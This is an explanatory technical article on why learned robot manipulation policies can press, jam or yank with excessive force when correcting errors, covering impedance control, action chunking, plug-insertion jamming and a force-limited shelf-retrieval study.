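# Excessive force and unsafe contact when learned robot manipulation policies correct their own errors

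## How a learned policy's commands turn into contact force

A manipulation policy is a learned program that maps camera images and other sensor readings to motion commands for a robot arm. Engineers use such policies for jobs like plugging in connectors, opening drawers and taking things from shelves, where nobody has measured the position of every object beforehand. The policies make errors, such as landing a plug on the rim of its socket or catching the edge of a box with the gripper. After an error, the policy usually makes a corrective motion to get back on course. Most policies command positions without directly setting the force that results, so a corrective motion that meets an obstacle can press, wedge or pull far harder than the task needs. The excess force can damage the object or the robot, or injure a person within reach.

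Early industrial robots mostly avoided the problem. Neville Hogan observed in *Impedance Control* (1985) that most successful applications until then relied on position control, and that some of the best, such as spray painting and welding, involved almost no contact force. Drilling, grinding and bending were harder because they require the robot to do mechanical work on the object. Learned policies now take on many tasks of this harder kind, but they still mostly command positions.

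### From demonstrations to commands

Many manipulation policies come from imitation learning. A person steers the robot through a task many times, a computer records the camera images and the person's commands, and a neural network learns to predict the commands from the images. In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), the operator moves a pair of small "leader" arms by hand while two larger "follower" arms copy the joint angles. With about ten minutes of demonstrations, the policy could slot a battery or open a condiment cup in 80 to 90 percent of attempts. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a larger policy that takes a written instruction along with the images.

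Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), the method of Zhao and colleagues, predicts a short sequence of future actions, called an action chunk, which the robot then carries out. Chunks have since become a common design. Each action in the chunk is a target pose (the position and orientation that the arm should reach) or an equivalent set of joint angles. The policy sends these targets to a low-level controller, a simple and much faster loop that compares the target with the arm's present position and sets the motor torques. In *CompliantVLA-adaptor* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), for example, the VLA produces about three outputs per second, while the controller runs 1,000 times per second.

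When a policy learns by copying demonstrations, its errors can compound. A small error in one command takes the arm slightly off the demonstrated path, where the policy predicts a little worse, so the next error is larger. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces the study of this problem back to Pomerleau's work of 1988, at the start of imitation learning. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that for some systems, even though the system itself damps out disturbances, any smooth, deterministic imitator makes an error in execution that exceeds its error on the training data by a factor exponential in the length of the task. The proof uses specially constructed systems, so it does not predict that a given arm will drift exponentially, and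 methods such as action chunks and demonstrations with more spread can get around the bound. But an arm that does drift ends up out of distribution, in situations unlike those in the training data, and demonstrations seldom show the way back. Adding noise to the demonstrations to provoke recoveries can make a fine manipulation task fail outright, as Zhao and colleagues point out. The policy's corrective motion from such a state is therefore an extrapolation from its training data.

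### The spring between the target and the arm

Hogan's papers supply the standard description of what happens when the arm then touches something. Along any one direction, an arm can impose a force on an object or a motion, but never both, because the object's own mechanics settle the other quantity. Hogan concluded that a controller should set the relation between force and motion, which he called an impedance. In its simplest linear form, along one direction, the relation is:

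F = K(x_target − x) + D(v_target − v)

Here F is the force, in newtons, that the arm exerts on whatever it touches. The target position x_target and the arm's actual position x are in metres, and their difference is the position error. The stiffness K is the force that the controller adds per metre of position error. In the second term, v_target and v are the target and actual velocities, and the damping D, in newton-seconds per metre, is the force added per unit of velocity error. An arm under impedance control therefore behaves as if a spring and a damper connected it to the target pose. Hogan's full version subtracts a third term, mass times acceleration, which is zero when the arm is stationary against an obstacle.

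Hogan called the target a "virtual position" because the arm doesn't have to reach it, and it can even lie outside the arm's workspace. The target indicates where the arm will go in free space and determines how hard it will press against an obstacle.

If the stiffness is 1,000 N/m and the arm has run into something immovable, each millimetre of position error adds one newton of force. These values, and those derived from them below, are illustrative. Real arms depart from the spring-damper law in several ways. For instance, their motors have a maximum torque, and many cheap arms use a PID controller, which adds an integral term that sums the error over time. While that term is active, the force keeps growing even if the target stays still.

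A position-controlled arm needs a target beyond an object's surface to press on it, so such a target is not a fault in itself. Zhao and colleagues record the leader's joint positions, rather than the follower's, as the actions in their training data, because the gap between the two determines how much force the low-level controller applies. When an operator pushes a battery into its slot, the follower stops at the battery while the leader moves a little further. A policy that copies the leader learns to place its targets about the right distance inside solid objects in the situations that the demonstrations cover.

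Outside those situations the amount can be badly wrong. In *PACE*, a study of plug and key insertion by Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), operators inserted a two-pin plug with peak forces of about 10 N when the steering device let them feel the contact, and about 17 N when it did not. At the example's stiffness, the arm presses with 10 N when the target is 10 mm beyond the point where the plug stops. If the socket's face is 20 mm nearer than the policy's prediction implies, the same command presses with 30 N. Zhang, Huang and colleagues give 30 N as an example of a force threshold for contact-rich tasks, and they warn that current VLAs keep issuing position commands when the arm meets unexpected resistance.

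### Where each step starts from

Many policies output displacements, such as "2 mm forward", instead of absolute poses. The contact force depends heavily on the starting point from which the displacement is measured.

One option is to add each displacement to the previous target. This works well while the arm moves freely, because it follows the target closely. Once an obstacle blocks the arm, the target still advances 2 mm per step, so the force grows by 2 N per step. After 15 steps, or 0.75 seconds at 20 commands per second, the force is 30 N. The camera images may look normal throughout. The gripper appears to be a little short of its goal, and in the demonstrations, images like that are mostly followed by another step forward.

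The alternative is to add each displacement to the measured pose, the place where the arm actually is. The blocked arm then always has a target 2 mm ahead of it, and the force stays near 2 N however long the policy continues. This removes the build-up, but 2 N may be too weak for the task. A plug that needs 10 N never goes in. The policy could output steps of 10 mm, yet in free space those steps would let the arm travel at up to 20 cm/s at the same command rate. With measured-pose targets, one number governs both how fast the arm can move and how hard it can press, and a task may well call for slow movement and firm pressure. (Clipping the target to a maximum distance from the arm is a compromise between the two options.)

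This choice is part of the interface between the policy and the controller, so it is easy to overlook when reading a policy's outputs. The same sequence of displacements can produce much more contact force on one robot than on another.

Policies that output absolute positions, such as ACT, do not sum displacements over time, so their large position errors more often come from acting on old information.

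### The cost of acting on old observations

A chunk commits the robot to motions that the policy computed from an earlier image. Chen and colleagues use chunks of 20 actions at 20 actions per second, so each chunk lasts one second. They point out that the actions already generated don't reflect the latest observation, which is critical when contact changes in the middle of a chunk.

The gap converts directly into force. In this example, the target advances at a modest 5 cm/s, and the arm hits the obstacle just after the policy has taken its image. Each action in the old chunk is reasonable given the image it was based on. But if the robot carries on with that chunk for 0.8 s, or 16 of its 20 actions, the target moves 4 cm past the blocked arm, and the example spring then presses with 40 N.

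Averaging predictions can delay a policy's response to contact even when the policy is queried more often. ACT can run the policy at every time step and average all the overlapping predictions for the present moment, which makes the motion smoother. The weights decline exponentially from the oldest prediction to the newest. With chunks of 20 actions at 20 per second, predictions made before contact therefore keep more than half of the total weight for roughly the first half second after it. These older predictions assume free motion, so they reduce the effect of new images on the robot's commands.

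Shorter chunks reduce the time the arm moves without responding to new observations, but they can also lower the success rate. Chen and colleagues cut the chunk from 20 actions to 10 in a simplified version of their policy and tested both lengths on five insertion tasks. Success fell from 60.0 to 49.3 percent, a difference of 16 trials out of 150. The largest drop was for an Ethernet plug, which needs sustained force to get past its latch and went from 19 successes in 30 trials to 15. This is modest evidence, but it fits the reason designers adopted chunks in the first place. Choosing k actions at a time divides the number of decisions in a task by k, so errors have fewer chances to compound and the arm drifts less.

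Hogan's 1985 papers assumed a similar arrangement. A high-level planner may have sensors, but it does not use them to change its commands during a movement, and the controller underneath has to handle any contact. The same is true of a policy in the middle of a chunk, so for that fraction of a second only something faster than the policy can reduce the force.

### Impact and sustained pressing

So far the arm has been at rest against the obstacle, but force behaves differently at the moment of contact. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, a survey by Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), distinguishes high transient impacts at the onset of contact from the sustained forces of steady contact, and counts both as sources of damage or injury. Its practical definition of safety therefore includes bounds on the force's size, rate of change and impulse, which is the force summed over time.

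The example shows why a single bound would be awkward. Suppose the arm has an effective mass of 3 kg, meaning its apparent mass at the tip, and strikes a hard surface that acts like a spring with a stiffness of 100,000 N/m. The peak force is roughly the speed times the square root of the product of the mass and the surface's stiffness, which is about 27 N at 5 cm/s and nearly 140 N at 25 cm/s. The spike lasts less than 20 milliseconds, so it ends well before a policy running at 20 commands per second could respond. The controller's stiffness of 1,000 N/m has little effect on the peak because it is a hundred times smaller than the surface's.

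The force from sustained pressing depends on the controller's stiffness and the position error, and it can reach 30 N while the arm is stationary. A speed limit that makes impacts gentle barely reduces this force, because a slower target still builds up the same error, only later. Reducing the controller's stiffness lowers the sustained force for a given error but does little to reduce the impact force at first contact.

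### Pushing, jamming and yanking

The damage also depends on how the obstacle responds to the force. If it slides, the contact force settles at the level of friction. A 1 kg jar on a shelf with a friction coefficient of 0.4 starts to slide at about 4 N, which corresponds to 4 mm of position error in the example. The arm could push that jar off the end of the shelf without ever reaching a 30 N force limit. In this case, limiting where or how far the arm can move helps more than limiting its force.

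A jammed part stays put because contact and friction forces balance the applied push. Pressing harder can simply increase the friction that holds the part, and the position error grows with no visible progress. Repeated corrections can cause jamming by tilting a plug a little further each time. A force limit does respond to jamming, but a rising force doesn't always mean a jam. Chen and colleagues note that with the Ethernet plug, it may instead mean that the latch is giving way as it should. A limit low enough to stop every jam might also stop good insertions.

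When a stuck part suddenly comes free, the arm jerks. The motors do the work that a stretched spring would do, which equals half the stiffness times the square of the position error. For an error of 30 mm at 1,000 N/m, that is 0.45 J. Without damping, this energy would accelerate an effective mass of 3 kg to about 0.55 m/s, eleven times the approach speed of 5 cm/s. The arm would reach that speed in less than a tenth of a second, while a VLA running at 3 Hz takes a third of a second to produce its next output. The same can happen when the arm pulls on a box wedged in a shelf. The position error grows as the arm is commanded to retreat, and the box flies out when it comes free.

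Damping removes much of the speed. The controller of Zhang, Huang and colleagues sets D to 2ζ√(KM), where M is the effective mass and ζ, the damping ratio, is 0.7. In the example, D is about 77 N·s/m, and the peak speed after release falls to about 0.25 m/s if the target is stationary. This requires a fair estimate of the effective mass, which changes with the arm's posture, so the figure of 3 kg is a placeholder even for a single robot. Hogan calculated, for a simple three-link arm with its tip held in one place, that the effective mass in one direction varied between 0.32 and 1.82 kg as the last link turned through 90 degrees. The same stored energy would move the lighter configuration more than twice as fast.

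A force limit doesn't fully protect against yanking, because an arm pressing with the same force can store very different amounts of energy depending on its stiffness. Suppose the arm presses with 30 N before the part comes free, but with a quarter of the stiffness, 250 N/m. The position error is now 120 mm and the stored energy is 1.8 J, four times as much, so the undamped release speed doubles to about 1.1 m/s. The softer arm is gentler if the error stays at 30 mm, where it presses with only 7.5 N, but it is more dangerous on release if the target keeps advancing until the force reaches the limit. Some controllers therefore track energy as well as force. The survey by Zhang, Dai and colleagues describes "energy tanks", budgets for the energy a robot may put into its surroundings, as a way to cap impact energy and prevent runaway force under delay.

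## Plug insertion that jams under repeated corrections

Inserting a plug into a socket is a demanding test of corrective motions because an error of less than a millimetre can keep the plug from going in. Once the plug reaches the socket, the gripper and plug block the camera's view of the gap between plug and socket, so the policy has to correct small errors when its images contain the least information.

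Chen and colleagues at Xiaomi's robotics company in Beijing designed PACE for this situation. They trained it to insert a key, a two-pin plug, a three-pin plug, a USB connector and an Ethernet plug, using about 160 demonstrations of roughly 15 seconds for each of the five tasks. They ran 30 trials per task for each method, moving the socket within a 25 mm square between trials. A trial succeeded only if the plug or key was stable in place or made a working connection.

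The robot stopped automatically when the force at its wrist became excessive, and these trials counted as failures. Other failures included timeouts and plugs that never made contact, jammed at the edge, or came out again. The team turned off a function that would have clipped each step of motion, so that they could measure the policies' unmodified output. They did not report the force threshold or how many trials reached it.

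Policies that used cameras but no touch sensors mostly failed. ACT succeeded in 10.0 percent of trials on average. Diffusion Policy, which generates action chunks by gradually removing noise from random ones, reached 15.3 percent, and π0, a large pretrained VLA, reached 18.7 percent. Adding readings from a fingertip touch sensor to ACT's inputs raised its average to 39.3 or 46.0 percent, depending on how the network combined them with the images. PACE succeeded in 136 of 150 trials, or 90.7 percent. All the methods learned from the same demonstrations, so data quality doesn't explain the gap.

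PACE uses the touch readings in three ways. A running average, which changes over about a second, adjusts the network as it generates a chunk of actions, so that the network can produce different motions for searching and for steady pushing. A separate pathway compares the latest reading with the one from 0.15 seconds earlier. When contact changes abruptly, this pathway can alter the first five actions of the chunk, which cover a quarter of a second. The network also learns to predict how the touch readings will change, a task used only during training.

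Removing the corrections at contact events reduced performance the most: the average success rate fell to 66.7 percent, and successes with the three-pin plug fell from 28 to 18. The success rate was 78.7 percent without the running average and 85.3 percent without the prediction. But the corrections at contact events are still position commands. The network learned them by copying what the operator did after similar changes in touch, and its training objective does not penalize force.

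### How the corrections tilt the plug

An appendix to the PACE study describes a representative failure with the USB connector. The plug lands on the face of the socket instead of in the opening. The policy then corrects toward the opening, but it lifts and moves sideways at the same time, and it doesn't lift far enough for the plug to leave the surface. The plug's tip stays on the socket while the gripper moves over it, so the plug pivots on its tip and tilts.

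Each correction shifts the contact point slightly and tilts the plug further. Keys, USB connectors and Ethernet plugs are especially prone to this because they are narrow and flat, and the gripper's silicone pads do little to stop them from slipping or rotating between the fingers. After several corrections the plug jams, even though the gripper moved toward the correct position each time.

A little geometry shows how quickly the tilt can build up. If the fingers hold the plug 30 mm above its tip, moving them 2 mm sideways over a stuck tip tilts the plug by nearly 4 degrees. Three such corrections tilt it by about 11 degrees. (These lengths and the other worked examples in this section are illustrative.)

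The arm's spring-like behaviour suggests one reason the retreat may be too small. Suppose the plug presses on the socket with 10 N at a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, so the target is 10 mm below the socket's face. Raising the target by 5 mm would lift the plug 5 mm in free space, but here the target is still 5 mm below the face and the plug does not rise. The plug still presses with 5 N, and with a friction coefficient of 0.3, friction can hold the tip against a sideways force of up to 1.5 N. The friction disappears only when the target has risen the full 10 mm. Lifting the plug before moving it sideways avoids the problem if the lift is large enough. This explanation is an inference, since Chen and colleagues describe the motion but do not analyse the controller's part in it.

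No force measurements were published for the trial that jammed, and the force may not have risen much. When the grip is weak, the gripper pads slip and the plug rotates, which limits the sideways load. With a firmer grip, the same corrections would put more force on the plug and socket, and a force limit would be more likely to stop the robot.

A shifting grip can also help. Morgan, Bateux and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Generalized Robot Assembly through Compliance-Enabled Contact Formations*, used a compliant hand whose contacts with the part rearrange themselves under excessive force, and found that this helps eliminate jamming inside the hole. In the PACE failure, the slipping occurs while the tip is still on the socket's surface, and this lets the tilt accumulate.

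### Jamming and wedging

The standard account of why a tilted part sticks comes from the mechanical engineer Daniel Whitney. Whitney (2004), in *Rigid Part Mating*, a set of lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts with a round peg of diameter d and a hole of diameter D. The clearance ratio c is (D − d)/D. A tilted peg slides in until it touches the hole in two places: the rim of the hole presses on one side of the peg, and the peg's lower corner presses on the opposite wall. For a tilt of θ radians, this two-point contact begins at a depth l given by:

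l/D = c/θ

The more a peg is tilted, the shallower the depth at which it reaches two-point contact. For a 10 mm hole with 0.1 mm of clearance, the clearance ratio c is 0.01. A peg tilted by 1 degree then reaches two-point contact at a depth of 5.7 mm, and one tilted by 3 degrees reaches it at 1.9 mm. A peg tilted by more than √(2c), about 8 degrees here, can't enter the hole at all.

A peg jams when it is pushed in the wrong direction. In a vertical hole, the push on the peg has a downward part F_z and a sideways part F_x. The sideways part presses the peg against the wall, and friction can then resist sliding with a force of up to μF_x, where μ is the coefficient of friction. The peg moves down only if F_z is greater than μF_x. With μ at 0.3, the peg jams if the sideways force is more than about 3.3 times the downward force.

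That condition alone would be easy to meet, but the sideways force usually acts at the fingers, well above the tip, so it also levers the peg against both sides of the hole. Suppose the fingers push sideways with 5 N at 30 mm above the tip, and the peg is 5 mm deep. To keep the peg from turning, the rim has to push back with about 30 N and the opposite wall with about 25 N. Friction at these two contacts can then resist a downward push of roughly 16 N. At a depth of 10 mm, the leverage is smaller and friction can resist only roughly 8 N. A sideways correction is therefore most likely to jam the peg in the first few millimetres.

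Whitney combines the two effects in a diagram with axes F_x/F_z and M/(rF_z), where M is the turning moment at the peg's tip and r is the peg's radius. The peg slides in if the two ratios fall within a region around the origin, and jams otherwise. This region expands as the peg goes deeper. Doubling the forces and the moment together leaves both ratios unchanged, so a policy that keeps moving its target along the same wrong line increases the forces on the parts without freeing the peg. The robot has to change the direction of the push or reduce the leverage to free it.

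Wedging is harder to clear than jamming, because the peg won't go in however hard the robot pushes along the hole. Friction lets the force at a contact tilt away from the perpendicular by up to the arctangent of the friction coefficient μ, or about 17 degrees when μ is 0.3. If the two contact points are nearly level, the two contact forces can act toward each other along the line joining them. They then squeeze the peg and balance each other, so the compression can remain after the robot stops pushing.

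According to Whitney, wedging can happen if the tilt θ exceeds c/μ when two-point contact begins. For the example peg, this threshold is about 1.9 degrees, which corresponds to two-point contact less than 3 mm into the hole. A peg tilted between about 2 and 8 degrees can therefore still enter the hole, but it may wedge. In the earlier example, one correction with the tip stuck produces a tilt of nearly 4 degrees. These thresholds don't transfer directly to a USB plug, because it isn't a round peg and its shell and contacts bend.

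One mechanical remedy is remote center compliance, a spring mounting that makes the peg behave as if the robot held it at its tip. A sideways contact force then shifts the peg without tilting it. In Whitney's data, when the effective centre of the support is at the tip, almost no insertion force remains except the force needed to slide past the bevelled edge of the hole. The plug in the PACE failure moves in nearly the opposite way, with its tip fixed and its upper end shifting.

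### When rising force means progress

A rising force alone is a poor sign of jamming, because force also rises during successful insertions, even without a latch like the Ethernet plug's. In Whitney's curve of force against depth for a plain peg that goes in, the force rises at the bevelled edge and again during two-point contact, then falls as the leverage decreases.

To deal with jamming, PACE links its corrections to abrupt changes in contact rather than the amount of force. In one trial, the corrections changed sharply around collisions but did not simply grow with the high, steady force of the final push. Across 30 trials with the two-pin plug, corrections tended to be larger when contact changed faster, but the correlation was only 0.36, so the rate of change accounts for about 13 percent of the variation in correction size.

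That analysis does not cover the Ethernet plug, where the distinction matters most. PACE had its lowest score on this task, with 25 successes in 30 trials, and corrections at contact events made the least difference there. Without them, it still succeeded 21 times. The comparison is imprecise because there were so few trials. Chen and colleagues give a 95 percent confidence interval of 66 to 93 percent for the success rate with corrections. The latch could explain the result if it sometimes made the policy respond wrongly, since a latch snapping into place also changes the force abruptly.

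In *CoTacWAM*, a study of policies that combine a wrist camera with touch sensors, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that seating a plug correctly and pushing it against the socket panel can both produce substantial resistance. Their failure detector therefore uses the recent history of both force and motion. Strong resistance is consistent with a good insertion if the plug is advancing, but suggests an obstruction if it is not. The detector reports a failure only when the evidence persists, so a brief peak in force or a pause does not count.

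### Forces inherited from demonstrations

How hard a policy pushes depends partly on how hard the operator pushed during the demonstrations. Chen and colleagues tested this by recording two sets of 162 demonstrations of the two-pin task, with the same operator using the same hand-held steering device. The device reproduced the measured contact forces on the operator's hand in one set but not in the other.

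Without force feedback, the peak forces were higher on average (16.7 N against 10.0 N) and varied more. Their standard deviation was 7.1 N, compared with 2.2 N with feedback, so the hardest pushes went well above the average. The force also fluctuated more within each demonstration, with a variance of 12.7 N² instead of 4.8 N².

Policies trained on demonstrations recorded without force feedback did worse. PACE fell from 29 successes to 21 out of 30, and the simpler touch policy that had averaged 46.0 percent fell from 17 to 7. The team could not repeat the comparison on the other four tasks because operators without force feedback succeeded less than 30 percent of the time and could not supply enough good demonstrations.

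A policy could learn the operator's force directly from the training data, because the recorded actions are target joint angles, which reflect how hard the operator pushed. But the team measured peak forces in the demonstrations and not across the trials of the trained policies, so the experiment does not show directly that one policy pushed harder than the other. The success rate may also have been lower because more variable demonstrations are harder to imitate.

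Selecting demonstrations by their outcome would not filter out the more forceful ones, because insertions at 17 N and 10 N both count as successes. Anyone who wants a gentle policy also has to check the forces in the training data.

Force feedback also changed how operators responded to collisions. They backed away, searched and then pushed steadily, and these recoveries became part of the training data. The policy still made the shallow retreats that led to the USB failure. Chen and colleagues suggest adding more demonstrations of recovery after a collision. The useful ones would presumably include a complete lift before any sideways motion.

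### Withdrawing before another attempt

A simpler approach is to break contact completely and try again. This removes the friction at the tip and the sideways load, whatever caused them. But it does not straighten a plug that has rotated in the gripper, so the next attempt can fail in the same way unless the policy accounts for the plug's new angle.

In *Failure Forecasting Boosts Robustness of Sim2Real Rhythmic Insertion Policies*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used complete withdrawal for a robot that repeatedly fits a wrench over a nut and turns it. Sometimes friction held the wrench against the nut or the nut rotated out of alignment. A small neural network estimated the chance of success from the recent positions of the wrench and nut. If the estimate fell too low, the robot lifted the wrench toward its starting position for 15 steps and then returned control to the insertion policy.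 The policy receives the wrench's position relative to the nut, so a shift of the wrench in the gripper need not cause errors.

The team chose a fixed lift because learned recovery motions are unpredictable. The choice also affects force, because a fixed lift cannot turn into the mix of lifting and sliding that tilted the USB plug. In 50 real trials for each of three nut sizes, the policy succeeded 92 to 94 percent of the time without recovery and 96 to 100 percent with it. Recovery added only two to four successes per size, but the gain matters when the robot has to repeat the action. For the smallest nut, the expected number of consecutive successes before a failure rises from 11.5 to 24. The wrench openings were 1 to 2 mm wider than the nuts, so the fit was more forgiving than that of many connectors.

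In *Robust and Resilient Soft Robotic Object Insertion with Compliance-Enabled Contact Formation*, Shirasaka, Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues (2025) mounted the gripper on a soft wrist with three springs instead of relying on complete withdrawal. They divided the insertion into prepared motions, such as sliding the peg to the edge of the hole and pushing it down. After each motion, a vision-language model (which takes images and text but does not control the arm directly) assessed the result and selected the next motion. If the springs compressed beyond a set limit, the motion ended at once and recovery began. Since a spring's force rises with its compression, this indirectly limits the force along one direction.

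In simulation with varied friction, peg angles and hole positions, recovery raised the success rate for a round peg from 47 to 83 percent. On a real robot the method succeeded in 34 of 35 trials, although the team reports no real-robot trials without recovery for comparison. Most retries in simulation repeated the same motion, and 98 percent of failed downward pushes were followed by another push. This repetition contributed to many of the remaining failures, in which the camera check accepted a slightly misaligned peg. The wrist softened each push, but the camera check's error caused the robot to keep pushing until it reached the compression limit or ran out of attempts.

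When CoTacWAM's detector confirms a failure, the policy receives a record of the failed contact and an instruction to adjust, then withdraws the plug using a motion learned from corrective demonstrations. Normal insertion resumes only after the detector confirms that the plug has moved back, the load has fallen and the gripper still holds the plug. The PACE policy had no such check, so it could move sideways while the tip was still on the socket.

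With up to five retries allowed, insertion success rose from 50 to 80 percent (10 to 16 of 20 trials). In offline tests on recorded attempts, the detector caught 95.0 percent of insertion failures, but it identified both the failure and the completed recovery in only 86.3 percent of failed attempts. Jin and colleagues do not give a corresponding false-alarm rate.

These three retry studies report success rates but not contact force. Liu and colleagues used force feedback in the robot's controller to avoid strong contact, Shirasaka and colleagues used a force sensor only to check the compression limit, and Jin and colleagues supplied force readings to the detector. None of them compares peak forces with and without retries, so the success rates don't show whether retries make an insertion gentler. Chen and colleagues report forces in newtons, but only for the demonstrations and an example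 trial. With five retries, the plug may hit the socket six times. Waiting for sustained evidence of failure prevents unnecessary withdrawals, but it also makes each failed push last longer.

Pulling a plug out can also produce excessive force. Goli (2024) notes in *Jamming problems and the effects of compliance in dual peg hole disassembly* that parts with two pegs can jam or wedge during removal, and that misalignment can increase the reaction forces and damage the parts or the robot. Pulling harder on a stuck plug also risks a sudden release, so the robot needs a force limit for pulling as well as pushing.

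## Reaching into a packed cabinet without a sense of force

When a robot reaches between the objects on a full shelf, contact can happen anywhere along its hand and arm, often outside the camera's view, whereas a plug meets its socket at a known place directly in front of the gripper. The robot also rarely has a clear path to an object at the back, so it has to push other objects aside without crushing them.

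Brouwer, Citron and colleagues (2025) studied this task at Stanford University in *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter Using Multimodal Force Sensing*. Their robot had 120 seconds to find the one red object on a shelf, pick it up with a suction cup and bring it out. The team trained four versions of the same policy on the same demonstrations, differing only in which force readings they received.

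The shelf was 38 by 53 cm and 32 cm high. The team divided it into 35 cells, put a red tea box or can in one of the middle cells at the back, and placed 25 to 28 obstacles at random in the others. Objects covered between 42 and 52 percent of the shelf. About 10²⁰ arrangements were possible, so the policy could not succeed by memorising layouts.

The robot's hand was a slender tool with a suction cup, a fisheye camera and a pad of 49 touch sensors on each side. The pads could detect force changes of about 0.5 N. The torques at the arm's joints also provided an estimate of the net force on the arm. This estimate included contacts the pads missed, but noise from the arm's motion hid changes smaller than about 3.3 N.

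An object pushed by the robot slides away on an open table, but on a shelf it jams when it meets a wall or a row of other objects. The 1 kg jar from the earlier example slides at about 4 N, but once it jams, the force grows with the position error. The camera image may hardly change when the jar jams. The right correction is often to move sideways out of contact while still heading for the target.

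Some corrections help even if the robot does not sense the jam. *Tactile-Informed Action Primitives Mitigate Jamming in Dense Clutter* (Brouwer, Citron and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot with two prepared motions, burrowing and excavating, that loosen jammed objects. The robot got closer to its target even when it made these motions at fixed intervals. However, the robot was given the target's location and did not have to retrieve anything.

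### Setting the limits by damaging a cup and a box

To decide how much force was too much, the team steered the robot into a plastic cup until it cracked and into a cardboard tea box until it buckled or tore, three times each. In each trial they recorded the largest net force and the largest force on any single touch sensor, then averaged each quantity over the trials and rounded up. The thresholds were 26 N for the net force and 6 N for the force on any single sensor.

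The rules for the task limited impulse, so the team multiplied each threshold by a reaction time of 0.8 seconds:

I_net < 26 N × 0.8 s = 20.8 N·s

I_peak < 6 N × 0.8 s = 4.8 N·s

A trial that exceeded either limit counted as an excessive-force failure.

Each limit covers cases the other misses. Peak force is the better predictor of damage to an object, and it can be high even when the net force is low. If objects on the left and right each press on the hand with 10 N, the two forces cancel and the net force is zero, although the robot is squeezing both objects. The touch pads, however, cover only the sides of the hand, so they would not detect a forearm pressing on a box.

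The reaction time comes from the policy, which carries out a chunk of eight actions at ten per second before it produces new ones, so it may need 0.8 seconds to respond to a contact. The person giving the demonstrations needed about as long. This makes the limits reasonable for the policy, but a cup can crack in less than 0.8 seconds. The same formula would allow twice the impulse for a policy with chunks twice as long.

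Impulse limits mainly catch sustained pressing, and they also do little to catch impacts. The 25 cm/s impact in the earlier example, with a peak force near 140 N, has an impulse of at most about 1.5 N·s even if the arm rebounds at full speed, which is well under both limits.

Because the final threshold is an average of the damage tests, at least one trial must have damaged the object at or below it. The average also combines two objects that may differ in strength. A robot that stays within the thresholds could therefore still damage a weak cup. Brouwer and colleagues present the thresholds as reasonable for this task only.

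### The same demonstrations with different inputs

The demonstrator had no outside view of the shelf and steered the robot with a desktop controller that gave no force feedback. A screen showed the robot's camera image, a map of the touch readings, the state of the suction cup and a warning display. The warning display turned red when a force passed 80 percent of its threshold, at about 21 N net or 5 N on one sensor. If a demonstration exceeded an impulse limit, it ended automatically and the demonstrator had to repeat the scene. The team collected 100 successful demonstrations.

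All the training data therefore met the force limits. The plug experiments suggested that a policy needs gentle demonstrations to be gentle, and the cabinet study tests whether such demonstrations are enough.

All four versions used Diffusion Policy and received the camera image, the pose of the hand and a signal that the suction cup was holding something. One version also received the net force, one the touch readings, one both, and one neither. The team replaced the withheld readings with zeros during training and testing, and ran every version on the same 40 new scenes.

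The version with both kinds of force reading succeeded nine times for every five successes by the version with none, a relative gain of 80 percent. The versions with only one kind also did significantly better. All three versions with force readings had substantially fewer excessive-force failures and completed the task faster than the version with none, and the version with only the net force was the fastest. Training on gentle demonstrations was evidently not enough to prevent excessive force when the policy could not measure force.

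The version with both kinds of reading largely avoided time-outs, while the version without force readings had the most. The version with both therefore did not reduce excessive-force failures simply by avoiding contact, which would have caused more time-outs. The other three versions often pulled away from objects when contact was light, lost track of the target after clearing a path to it, or returned without it. Force readings helped the robot continue through harmless contact as well as escape harmful contact.

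The team trained each version only once, so the 40 scenes show how performance varies with the arrangement of objects, but not how much it would vary between training runs. The large difference between the version with no force input and the version with both inputs is therefore more reliable than the ranking of the two versions in between.

### Staying put under a large force

The team also examined how the robot reacted to large forces. For every time step at which the net force exceeded 26 N or a touch sensor exceeded 6 N, they measured how far the hand moved in the next 0.8 seconds. If it moved less than 0.5 cm, they counted a failed reaction. The version without force readings had 412 failed reactions over its 40 trials, and the version with both kinds of force readings had 22.

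These are counts of time steps, so a single long press can contribute several. The totals also depend on how often each version got into trouble and how long its trials lasted. The ratio of about 19 to 1 is strong evidence that the version without force readings spent much more time pinned against objects, but it does not mean this version was 19 times as likely to ignore a given contact.

The measure also does not show what the policy commanded. When the hand stays still under a large force, its target pose may be stationary or may still be advancing into a jam. A hand that shoves an obstacle 1 cm further into the shelf counts as having reacted. Comparing the target poses with the measured poses would separate these cases.

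The 22 remaining failures show that a force reading is only an input. The policy learns to associate it with certain motions, but nothing prevents the policy from pressing harder. The touch readings also had a limited range, because the team converted them into a small colour image whose scale ended at 5 N for force perpendicular to the pad. If the image clips larger values, as a fixed colour scale implies, the policy cannot distinguish a 6 N contact from a 12 N one. Demonstrations ended when they exceeded a force limit, so the training data contained few examples of recovering from forces well above it.

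### Copying a reaction without its cause

Brouwer and colleagues suspect that causal confusion explains the poor results without force readings. In imitation learning, causal confusion means that a policy bases its actions on something that happened to accompany the demonstrator's actions rather than on what caused them. They take the framework from de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, who showed in 2019 that giving a policy more information can make it worse. For instance, a policy that receives its own past actions may learn to repeat them instead of responding to the current scene, because a demonstrator's successive actions are usually similar.

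In the cabinet task, the demonstrator reacted to force warnings on the screen. Suppose the demonstrator often moved quickly to the right after a large force on the left, and one face of a yellow box happened to be visible at the top right of the camera image in many of those moments. A policy without force readings can't learn that the force prompted the movement, so it may learn to move right whenever it sees that face. When the yellow box appears on a new shelf, the robot would then move right even if there were no force on the left. Enough of these unnecessary corrections would use up the 120 seconds.

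This account fits the pattern of time-outs. The demonstrator used both the net force and the touch readings, and every version that lacked either timed out more often than the version with both. Accidental associations would also be easy to learn from only 100 demonstrations of such varied scenes.

A simpler explanation also fits. Two camera images can look nearly identical even when the force on the side of the hand differs, and the demonstrator will have retreated in one case and carried on in the other. Diffusion Policy can represent several possible actions for the same image. Without force readings, it may retreat sometimes and press on at other times, in roughly the same proportions as the demonstrator, even without any misleading visual cue.

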